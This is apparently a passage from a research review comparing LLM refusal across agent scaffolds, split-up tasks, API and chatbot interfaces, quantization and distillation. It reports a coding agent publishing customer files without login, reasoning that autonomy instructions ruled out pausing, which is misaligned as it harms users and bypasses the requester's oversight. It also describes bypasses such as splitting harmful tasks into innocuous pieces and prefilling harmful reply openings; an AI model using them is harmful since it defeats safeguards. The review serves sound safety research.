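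Greater scientific ability does not explain the increases in harmful compliance either. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% without a scaffold, 76% in STELLA, 70% in Biomni, 68% in ChemToolAgent and 28% in DrugAgent. Harmful compliance rose most in DrugAgent, the only scaffold that lowered the score, and did not rise in STELLA, which raised the score most. Lee and colleagues list system instructions, added context, repeated calls, tools and coordination as possible causes, but did not separate their effects for plain requests.

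GPT-6-Luna's harmful compliance barely changed in any scaffold, but its explicit refusal rate fell from 46.0% without a scaffold to 8.7% in DrugAgent. Refusals were counted by keyword, so the drop may not be real. If it is, most of DrugAgent's replies neither refused nor gave harmful help, and a more capable model in the same scaffold might do more damage. The judges that scored harmful compliance all used GPT-5.5, and no chemists checked whether the advice would work.

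These results are compatible with Gringras's. Most of Gringras's questions give a model no reason to refuse, whereas every request in the chemistry study is harmful. Gringras also used simple scaffolds that mostly kept the benchmark's own instructions, while the research agents have their own instructions and tools. Merely showing a model tools can lower refusal, so some of the increase in the research agents may not come from their number of steps. In both studies, a scaffold's effect depended heavily on the model inside it.

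### The same model in different coding tools

Coding agents allow a more direct comparison because several of them can run the same model. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in up to five such scaffolds. Each of its 212 coding tasks has a built-in risk, such as leaking a password, and a harmless twin. Programs checked whether the harm occurred. The results include only tasks whose harmless twin the agent completed in all four attempts, so an agent cannot appear safe just because it is incompetent. A task counts as harmful if the agent caused the harm in at least one of four runs.

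| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 45.5% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 77.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 37.0% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 18.7% | 28.8% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.8% | 57.4% | 56.5% | – | 63.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | 27.7% | 23.7% | 20.9% | – |

GLM-5.3 caused harm on 58 of 204 tasks in Mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source scaffold, and on 157 of 204 in OpenAI's Codex. It completed 96.2% of the harmless counterparts of these tasks in both scaffolds, so ability does not explain the gap. Most other models in the table varied much less, and no scaffold was safest for every model.

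Some variation between scaffolds is normal. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared four models on 58 chains of ordinary coding tasks. Between 67% and 90% of the chains had the same outcome in another scaffold as in Mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3's rise in harm is a net shift of 99 tasks toward harm, which normal variation would not produce.

Feng and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's instructions affect refusal. Codex instructs the model to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", while Mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no such instruction. In one Codex run, a user asked Kimi K3 to let anyone download internal support files without logging in. The model noted that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but reasoned that its instructions to work autonomously ruled out stopping to ask, and published the files. In another run with the same instructions, it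 decided that autonomy did not override safety and stopped.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. GLM-5.3 also caused much more harm in Pi than in Mini-SWE-agent, although neither scaffold tells the model to keep going. Kimi K3, the model in the example, was only 4 points worse in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent. Nobody has yet removed the instruction from Codex and repeated the test.

The benchmark also measures harm rather than refusal. In some tasks the user asks for the harmful action, but in others the instruction is hidden in a file or a tool's output, and the agent has to notice it. Feng and colleagues also switched off the approval steps in Codex and Claude Code, so the figures do not measure those products with all their safeguards on.

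### When no single step reveals the purpose

A scaffold that delegates work can leave each agent unaware of the overall goal. A person can produce the same effect deliberately by splitting a harmful task into separate requests. For example, someone who wants payment for work that nobody did might ask for an invoice layout in one conversation and for payment of an approved invoice in another, and neither request would show that the work was never done.

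In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) measured how splitting a task affects refusal by giving seven agents 253 harmful tasks, such as financial crime and tampering with audit records, first whole and then in pieces. The agents kept no memory of earlier pieces, but their changes to files and databases remained.

| Measure | Whole task | Task in pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, six agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
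| Refusal rate, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Harmful task completed, six agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
| Harmful task completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

Refusal dropped sharply even though a divided task counted as refused if the agent declined any one of its pieces, and the average task had six. When agents failed to complete a divided task, it was usually because they made a mistake with the software, not because they refused.

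These agents may have refused roughly what they could recognize as harmful, so they had not necessarily become more willing to help with harm. Three separate safety models labelled about 97% of the pieces harmless when given them one at a time, and human labels mostly agreed. If 3% of pieces look harmful and a task has six, about 17% of tasks (1 − 0.97⁶) would contain at least one suspicious piece. The agents' refusal rates of 5.5% to 16.6% are close to or below that figure.

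Training a model to refuse more of these pieces would therefore mostly increase over-refusal. A better defence would look at several requests together. Kothamasu and colleagues describe one proposal that stores a user's recent requests and checks whether they are harmful in combination, but an attacker could avoid it by splitting the requests across several accounts or models.

The problem should be easier to solve inside a single scaffold, because the software has the whole request and could use one model call to judge it before any worker acts. In Gringras's map-reduce design, the reducer also receives the full request, but only after the workers have finished and any tool calls have run.

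## Does the same model refuse alike through an API, a chatbot and other interfaces?

The same model can behave differently through an API and in a chatbot, but few studies have measured whether it also refuses differently. Researchers run most safety tests through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests to the model and makes tests easy to automate, while most people use a chatbot. The most direct comparison covers only 100 sensitive prompts, and it shows either almost no difference or a very large one, depending on who labelled the replies. Larger studies found differences in accuracy, bias and sycophancy, so a refusal rate measured through an API may not hold for the chatbot.

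### What stands between the user and the weights

The table adapts a list of layers from *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026). A provider can change most of these layers without modifying the model's weights.

| Layer | In a chatbot | Through an API |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The provider's hidden instructions | The developer's instructions, or none |
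| Routing | The provider picks the model version, perhaps by account or subscription | The developer names a model |
| Memory | Saved facts about the user and earlier messages | Only what the developer sends |
| Search and other tools | May run automatically | Run only if the developer turns them on |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | The provider's choice | The developer can set some of them |
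| Chat template and inference engine | The provider's choice | The host's choice |
| Filters | May stop the request or the reply | May stop the request or the reply |
| Display | May reformat, cut or replace the reply | Raw text |

People who run an open model on their own computers choose both the template and the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model. Some APIs also let the caller write the start of the model's reply, which can weaken refusal.

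A system prompt can change how readily a model refuses without making it better at recognizing harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with a method from psychology called signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the model separates harmful from safe requests better, and a lower c means it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

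The study gave 13 models system prompts with eight different priorities. The average c, the threshold for refusing, was 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering and 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. The effects on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones, were smaller and varied between models. If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the study's averages, the drop in c raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. A chatbot with a cautious hidden prompt could therefore refuse more often than the same model does through an API, without being better at recognizing harm. The evidence is weaker for the three commercial models, which responded to no more than 30 requests per prompt.

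### Refusals by the model and blocks by a filter

A chatbot's refusal may not come from the model. A filter can stop a request before it reaches the model or remove the reply afterwards. The user gets no answer in either case, but retraining the model would change only the refusals it generates.

Filters can also act on requests sent through an API. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) screened six commercial models on 7,664 prompts through official APIs, with the providers' safety layers active. Jordan logged blocks by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model, because earlier turns in a conversation could not change a block. Testers who want to know how often the model itself refuses also need to count the two separately.

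Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, traced where Chinese chatbot services filter questions and replies. In March 2025 they sent 80 politically sensitive questions to five services, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and repeated each one five times. They also inspected the data passing between the browser and the server. All five services blocked some questions on arrival and some replies that the model had begun or finished. Doubao blocked 14 of the 240 question versions at least once, and Baidu-Chat blocked 186.

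When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the model wrote an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning. Other blocks look like refusals by the model. Doubao, for example, displays "Sorry, I can't answer your question" as an ordinary reply, so a tester who reads only the screen would probably conclude that the model had refused.

In four of the services, if the filter blocked a question once, it blocked it in all five runs. Blocks on replies were less consistent. By the researchers' count, only 29 of the 349 queries with a blocked reply had one in every run. The model words its reply differently each time, so the reply may or may not contain what triggers the filter. The questions concern politics rather than dangerous help, but a filter for harmful requests could also check both questions and replies.

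### A direct comparison of moderated replies

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the API and website replies of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 to 100 sensitive statements in October 2025. The topics ranged from Tiananmen Square to killing a national leader. Judges decided which of the two replies was more "moderated", a label that covers warnings and caveats as well as refusals. The table shows the number of statements on which each interface was stricter.

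| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, working together | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter. Every judge's labels lean that way, but the differences in the human and GPT-4o labels could be due to chance (McNemar's test, p ≥ 0.12). Only Claude's labels show a clear difference, and Claude agreed with the human annotators on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs.

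The length of the replies may have affected the scoring, because a longer reply has more room for a caveat. The study also used a small classifier that labels single replies as moderated or not. It flagged 86% of ChatGPT's website replies and 26% of its API replies, but 78% of Gemini's website replies and 89% of its API replies. In both products, the interface with more flags also gave longer replies. ChatGPT wrote about twice as much on the website, and Gemini wrote about a third more through the API.

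The design has other weaknesses. The study collected only one response to each statement from each interface, so it cannot separate the effect of the interface from ordinary variation between runs. It put an added instruction to respond as an expert in the system prompt for the API but in the user's message on the website. It also included no harmless statements for comparison, so it could not measure over-refusal.

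### Seven systems and nine benchmarks

The largest controlled comparison of APIs and chatbots, by Wang and colleagues at Stanford University, tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks: six of general ability and one each of factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy. It did not measure refusal of harmful requests. The researchers sent identical prompts to the API and the chatbot within seconds of each other and repeated each one five times. They used a fresh browser session for each run and switched off memory and tools. Gemini's search could not be switched off, so they added an instruction not to use it.

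Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). Two runs of the same question also agreed more often through the API, at 96.9% compared with 94.8%. The averages hide large differences between individual results:

| System and test | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, sycophancy | 72.6% | 44.2% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking, WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning) | 94.0% | 75.0% |
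| Claude Haiku 4.5, MMLU (general knowledge) | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, BBQ (social bias) | 91.5% | 93.9% |

In the sycophancy test, the model reads about a conflict twice, each time from a different person's point of view. It fails if it sides with the narrator both times. A higher score means less sycophancy.

The seven systems also ranked differently through the API and the chatbot. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order. Near-ties explain part of the difference. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on the test of factual knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%.

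Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Adding published copies of the system prompts lowered agreement between runs almost to the chatbots' level. But the average accuracy gap between the API and the chatbots, counting differences in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. In a smaller test with four models and two benchmarks, temperature and other sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. The amount of reasoning mattered in only one of eight comparisons. The published prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the real ones could still account for some of the gap.

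Some of the gap could also come from different model weights. Providers do not generally reveal which exact version answers in a chatbot, so the researchers matched each chatbot to the closest API model by name and documentation.

The sycophancy test showed the largest average gap, at 11.9 points, more than twice that of any other test. Refusal also depends on how a provider wants its product to treat users, so it too might differ more than accuracy does, though it would be hard to predict which interface would refuse more. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 replies from four products and found that the chatbots were usually more sycophantic than the APIs. DeepSeek was an exception, siding with both people in a conflict 43% of the time in the chatbot and 82.3% of the time through the API.

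*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) examined a behaviour closer to refusal, suggesting that users seek help. ChatGPT-4o did this 40 times as often in the chatbot as through the API, and it showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour overall through the API. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the chatbot did worse. These comparisons can also go out of date. In one round of tests in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast gave a pseudo-scientific claim similar scores through the API (74.8) and on the website (71.7). In another round, the API score stayed at about 75 while the website's scores fell towards zero.

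### ChatGPT with and without web search

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether web search changes the gap. They gave GPT-5.3 Instant 198 questions from BBQ and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety benchmark. They ran each question three times in each setting. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Test | API | Chatbot |
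|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Turning on search lowered accuracy in both interfaces, and on SafetyBench it moved the chatbot ahead of the API. A test with search off may therefore not predict which interface does better with search on.

Much of the variation also appeared between runs on the same interface. On BBQ without search, two API runs gave different answers to 8.9% of questions, and two chatbot runs differed on 10.0%. An API run and a chatbot run differed on 13.0%, only 3 to 4 points more.

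The model declined to answer only six times in 4,812 replies, all on BBQ questions with search off. The six refusals came from four questions, only one of which the model refused in both interfaces. Multiple-choice questions give a model little reason to refuse, and six refusals are too few to show whether it refuses more often in one interface than the other.

### Judging an action and taking it

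Interfaces also differ in the kind of response they ask for. One program may ask a model whether an action is safe, while another lets it act. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, wrote 300 pairs of situations in which an agent could take a particular action, such as uploading a file. The two versions of each situation differ in one fact, such as whether company policy permits the upload. Six models responded in three ways:

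- In the judgment channel, the model states whether to allow or block the action.
- At the checkpoint, it must either take the action or stop.
- In the open channel, it can take the action, choose a different one or stop.

The researchers measured how much the changed fact affected the response. For the checkpoint and the open channel, this sensitivity is

Δ = P(takes the action | safe) − P(takes the action | unsafe).

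For judgments, the score is the probability of blocking the unsafe action minus the probability of blocking the safe one. A score of 100 points means the model always distinguishes the two versions, and 0 means the fact makes no difference.

| Model | Judgment | Checkpoint | Open action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
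| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

Every model was most sensitive when it judged the action and least sensitive when it could act freely. GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions when judging them but took 98.3% of them when it could act freely. It ranked third among the models at judging and last at acting, so asking models what is safe would not reliably identify the one that acts most safely.

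Sensitivity in the open channel also depended on the type of fact. Four models, including Qwen and Mistral, still responded strongly when an explicit rule prohibited the action. When the danger came from the action's effects, sensitivity fell to about 3 points or less for Gemma, DeepSeek and GLM.

In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the instructions and the available actions separately. Presenting the choice as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Offering other actions had effects that varied in size and direction. The checkpoint instructions combined several cues, so the experiment does not show which one helped. It also recorded only the first response, before any tool ran, and an agent that picks another action has not necessarily refused. Even so, a product that makes the model stop and decide may get safer choices than one that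 lets it continue. The presence of tools cannot explain the difference, because both versions involve actions.

### Hosts, inference engines and voice

Many companies host the same open models and sell access to them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compares these hosts using late-2025 data from AI Ping, a measurement service run by the researchers' own company. Of the 29 hosts AI Ping listed, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Hosts of the same model differed in speed, maximum text length, supported request formats and error handling. They may also use different quantization and safety filters, which could change how often users get a refusal. The study did not measure refusals or confirm that the hosts ran identical weights.

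The evidence on inference engines is indirect. Kadadekar's batching tests suggest that small differences in arithmetic rarely change a safety label, but an engine that alters the template or system prompt could have a much larger effect. Kadadekar's audit of quantized copies cannot isolate the engine's effect, because the engine changed along with the format.

In voice products, the model has to interpret sound as well as words. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether audio models refuse harmless spoken requests that seem dangerous. System prompts that stressed safety generally raised over-refusal, and prompts that stressed helpfulness tended to lower it, although the MiMo-Audio model changed little. Adding a written description of the background context also reduced over-refusal, which suggests that the models had not fully used the context in the audio. Neither result shows whether a model refuses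 a spoken request as often as the same request in writing.

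## Do capabilities survive these changes better than refusals?

Capabilities survive better than refusals in some cases and worse in others. The result depends largely on which capability a tester measures and how the tester compares a drop in capability with a drop in refusals when the two start from different levels.

### Four ways to compare two losses

In an invented example, compression lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 90% and its score on a knowledge test from 80% to 74%.

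| Comparison | Refusal rate | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 8 | 6 |
| Share of the starting value kept | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Failures | 2% → 10% (5 times as many) | 20% → 26% (1.3 times as many) |
| Odds of success | 49 to 1 → 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 → 2.8 to 1 |

Refusal and knowledge survived about equally well when measured by the share kept, but refusal did far worse when measured by the increase in failures. That increase matters to someone worried about misuse, because five times as many harmful requests now get past the model, while someone who wants help with office work will care more about how many answers are still right.

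The starting level matters too. A refusal rate of 98% is close to its ceiling, so it can fall a long way but can rise by only 2 points. Suppose that compression reverses a share f of all outcomes at random, successes and failures alike. A success rate p then becomes

p′ = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × f.

If f is 10%, a score of 80% falls to 74%, a refusal rate of 98% falls to 88.4%, and a score of 50% stays at 50%. The refusal rate in the example fell only to 90%, so refusals held up slightly better than they would have under this equal disturbance, even though failures grew fivefold.

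### Steady scores can hide changed answers

The score stays at 50% in this calculation although a tenth of the answers have changed. In *Accuracy is not all you need* (2024), Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft Research called such changed answers "flips" and found them in compressed models whose accuracy was close to the original's. The compressed models also did significantly worse on MT-Bench, where a model writes its own answers, so similar accuracy did not mean their abilities were intact.

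*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports 1,707 evaluations of compressed models, of which 145 had exactly the same accuracy as the original model. In half of those 145, more than 7% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the most extreme case, a 7-billion-parameter model compressed with GPTQ and tested on 198 questions lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others, so about a third of its results changed while its score stayed the same.

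Tests of social bias show the same pattern. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) examined 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased without any change in the overall score. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Averages over several models can also hide changes in refusal. The eight small models that Abbas and colleagues tested refused, on average, 18.6% of XSTest's safe prompts before quantization and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

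A fair comparison therefore needs the same kind of measure for refusals and capabilities. Counting every refusal that changes, but only the net change in a test score, will make refusals look more fragile even if compression disturbs both equally.

### Abilities and safety in the same compressed models

The broadest comparison is *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), which compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B by quantization and by pruning, and also tested smaller models that other researchers had distilled from these two. Each score is the percentage of the original model's result that the compressed version kept, averaged over several tests, so 100 means no loss. The table shows about half of the 17 combinations of model and method.

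| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit AWQ | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| Llama, 4-bit GPTQ | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama, Wanda (half the weights pruned) | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 |
| Llama, Minitron-Width (distilled) | 95.1 | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen, 4-bit AWQ | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen, 4-bit GPTQ | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| Qwen, Wanda (half the weights pruned) | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
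| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone (distilled) | 91.9 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Whether safety seems more fragile than a model's abilities depends largely on which ability it is compared with. Safety kept a smaller share than knowledge in ten of the 17 combinations, but a smaller share than reasoning in only four, all versions of Qwen.

How much of an ability seems to survive can depend on the test. The pruned Llama kept 70% of its original score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 25% of its original score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Guessing does not help on GSM8K, but GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice with four options, so a model that guessed every answer would score about 25%. Because the original Llama scored only 33.3%, a pruned version that only guessed would appear to keep three-quarters of its ability.

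The safety score has a similar weakness. It averages resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer safe ones, so losses and gains can cancel out. Suppose a model's resistance to jailbreaks does not change, its refusal of harmful requests falls from 90% to 80%, and its willingness to answer safe ones rises from 70% to 80%. It keeps 100%, 89% and 114% of its original results, which average 101%. The score would show no loss of safety, although the model now fails to refuse twice as many harmful requests. Since damage can also make a model look safer, the pruned Llama's score of 100.7 does not prove that its refusals survived.

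Von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how much general performance a version kept and how much safety it kept. The correlation between general performance kept and truthfulness kept was 0.73. Seventeen combinations from two models are too few to rule out a moderate link between performance and safety, but the result doesn't support inferring safety from performance.

Knowledge may survive well partly because researchers usually check compression methods on knowledge tests and keep the methods that pass. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the usual calibration text with reasoning problems, a pruned Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 36.9% to 55%. The same change did not significantly improve quantized models. So, at least for pruning, which abilities survive depends partly on what the developer tries to preserve.

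### Comparing decisions with equal margins

Another way to compare refusals with abilities is to look at individual decisions. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama did this for sixteen quantized models in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them* (2026). Besides finding that quantization shrinks margins, they found, according to Kaya, that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the shrinking as roughly linear, which gives a simple model of a margin m after quantization:

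m′ = a × m + noise, with a between 0 and 1.

Shrinking a decision's margin makes the decision easier for noise to reverse, but shrinking alone cannot reverse it, because a positive margin stays positive. A decision whose margin is twice the standard deviation of the noise flips about 2% of the time. If quantization first shrinks that margin to 70% of its size, the decision flips about 8% of the time. In the small decision-making model that *Sirius-Tiamat* tested, margins shifted downwards instead, which can reverse decisions with small margins even without noise.

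Comparing refusals with correct answers that started with the same margin is a fairer test than comparing overall rates. If the refusals flip more often, refusal is more fragile. If both flip equally often, a larger fall in the refusal rate than in accuracy may only mean that the tester chose harmful requests close to the model's boundary and easy questions far from it.

### Results from each kind of change

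The next table lists one or two results from each body of evidence. Each row shows whether ability and refusal changed together, but the measures differ too much to compare rows directly.

| Change | Model | Ability | Refusal or harm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ | Llama 3.2 1B | Answer similarity up 8.5 points | Refusal rate down 68.2 points | Kadadekar |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | Llama 3.2 3B | Log-probability per token down 0.038 | Compliance with jailbreaks 45.0% → 34.8% | Kaya |
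| Distillation on ordinary instructions | Gemma 2 2B | Task score 22.4 → 30.2 | Harmful compliance 16.0% → 51.4% | Budathoki and colleagues |
| Distillation on o1-mini's safety replies | Qwen3 8B | GSM8K 92.1% → 87.5% | Harmful compliance 5.7% → 8.3% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Chemistry tools (ChemToolAgent) | GPT-5.2 | Science score 62% → 68% | Harmful compliance 2% → 20% | Lee, Sriram and Erichson |
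| Scaffold with several agents (DrugAgent) | GPT-5.2 | Science score 62% → 28% | Harmful compliance 2% → 72% | Lee, Sriram and Erichson |
| Mini-SWE-agent replaced by Codex | GLM-5.3 | 96.2% of harmless tasks completed in both | Tasks with harm 28.4% → 77.0% | Feng and colleagues |
| API replaced by chatbot | Seven systems | Accuracy down 3.4 points | Not measured | Wang and colleagues |

When ability holds up and refusal does not, people often say that refusal is fragile. Three different claims can lie behind this:

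- Refusal is more fragile if the same disturbance breaks refusals more often than it breaks other behaviour that the model held equally firmly.
- Refusal was not trained for the new setting if the model learned to refuse in chat and the lesson did not carry over. In that case nothing has broken, and further training in the new setting should help.
- The capability measure is too coarse if the model's abilities suffered as well but the test could not detect it. A harder or more detailed test should then reveal the damage.

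### Quantization

At 4 bits, scores on common ability tests often hold up better than refusals, but many quantized models keep both. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and found that 4-bit weights were nearly lossless with the best methods. The smallest model's average score fell by 1.36 points. At 3 bits, losses reached 3 points or more, which the study classes as risky. Refusal also stayed almost level in most models quantized to llama.cpp's 4-bit Q4_K_M format.

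Where capabilities appear to survive better than refusals, coarse measures of capability explain part of the gap. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, 4-bit GPTQ quantization barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test (61.38% before and 61.36% after), but lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 30.2% to 19.8%. Kadadekar's quality scores would probably miss this kind of damage. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* uses perplexity, which is also coarse because it averages over ordinary text.

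Some quantized models contradict the claim that abilities outlast refusals. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B lost answer quality and refusals together, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more jailbreak prompts while its predictions of ordinary text became slightly worse, so its refusal behaviour was sensitive to rounding but not fragile.

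Capabilities and refusals have no fixed relation that a tester could rely on. Kadadekar tracked 36 pairs of measures, each combining one measure of quality with one of safety, as model precision fell. In every pair, quality and safety moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

Abilities also fail abruptly when precision gets low enough. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three Polish-language models on 67 tasks that required tools. One 7-billion-parameter model passed 44.8% of the tasks at 8 bits and 46.3% in a 3-bit format, but only 14.9% in the 2-bit format Q2_K. The other two models also collapsed between the same two formats. The 7-billion-parameter model's drop of 31.4 points is larger than the largest judged change in refusal among Kadadekar's Q2_K copies, 16.4 points, although the models and tests were different.

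### Distillation

A distilled student tends to gain whatever its training rewards, and it can lose other things. Budathoki and colleagues measured an ability that the training directly rewarded, so their result is weak evidence that refusal is more fragile than abilities in general.

The o1-mini experiment reversed the arrangement by training on replies to harmful prompts, with no mathematics. Zhang and colleagues then found that all three students had become worse at GSM8K:

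| Student | GSM8K before → after | Loss in mathematics (points) | Rise in harmful compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 70.4% → 62.6% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.6% → 53.0% | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92.1% → 87.5% | 4.6 | 2.6 |

Mathematical performance fell more than safety in Llama and Qwen, while safety fell more in Gemma. The order is the same when we compare the relative increase in failures instead of the drop in points. Llama made 1.26 times as many mathematical errors as before and 1.11 times as many harmful replies, while Gemma made 1.19 times as many errors and 4.3 times as many harmful replies. Mathematical performance still declined when the students trained only on simple refusals, even though Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start. Developers who use distillation therefore need to check both abilities and refusals carefully, whichever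 they are trying to improve.

### Tools and scaffolds

Adding tools often makes a model refuse less while leaving its abilities intact or improving them. Changing the scaffold can have a similar effect, as the table above shows for GLM-5.3 in Codex.

Agent scaffolding does not change the model's weights, so it does not damage the refusal behaviour stored in them. The results fit better with the explanation that refusal training does not fully extend to tool calls. If that is the cause, training on written refusals should help only some models, depending on how closely each one connects written refusals with tool calls. Nawal and colleagues found such mixed results, with clear success in only three of seven models.

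A scaffold can damage abilities too, as DrugAgent did with GPT-5.2 and Gringras's map-reduce design did on TruthfulQA. If a model scores poorly on harmful requests in such a scaffold, the cause may be lost information or muddled instructions that also affect ordinary work.

### Chatbots and APIs

The evidence on interfaces does not support the idea that capabilities survive better than refusals. In the Stanford audit by Wang and colleagues, all seven systems were 1.9 to 4.6 points less accurate in the chatbot than through the API. The largest gap, for GPT 5.4 Thinking, was about as large as the difference between two versions of GPT tested through the API.

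The audit did not measure refusal, and the human labels in the small comparison by Lipphardt and colleagues showed no clear difference between the interfaces. Moving from an API to a chatbot may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat without weakening refusal, but no study has measured both on the same systems with enough harmful requests to tell.

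## Which explanations of fragile refusal fit the evidence?

Researchers have proposed five main explanations, and each fits only part of the evidence. Gaps in safety training best explain why models refuse less when they have tools. Changes to the first few words of a reply explain much of the loss of refusal after further training, including distillation. Treating refusal as a threshold decision helps explain the effects of quantization, but not why some quantized copies refuse more. Nobody has yet measured a clear difference in refusal between chatbots and APIs for a theory to explain.

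### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. The probability of a harmful reply is

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful continuation | compliant opening).

Suppose both probabilities on the right are 0.9 before safety training, so the model gives a harmful reply 81% of the time. If training lowers the first to 0.01 and leaves the second unchanged, that rate falls to 0.9%. The model looks safe, but anything that gets it past the opening raises the rate to 90%.

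Two experiments by Qi and colleagues support this. The pretrained model Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When they started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. They then started the chat version's replies with the first tokens of a harmful reply. The table shows how often it complied. It gave no harmful replies when it wrote its own opening.

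| Tokens supplied | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Recovery training mixed ordinary instructions with 256 examples in which a harmful reply breaks off and turns into a refusal. Its success shows that refusal is shallow because of the training data, not because of a limit on what models can learn. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a different method, training in stages, which suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary preference training did.

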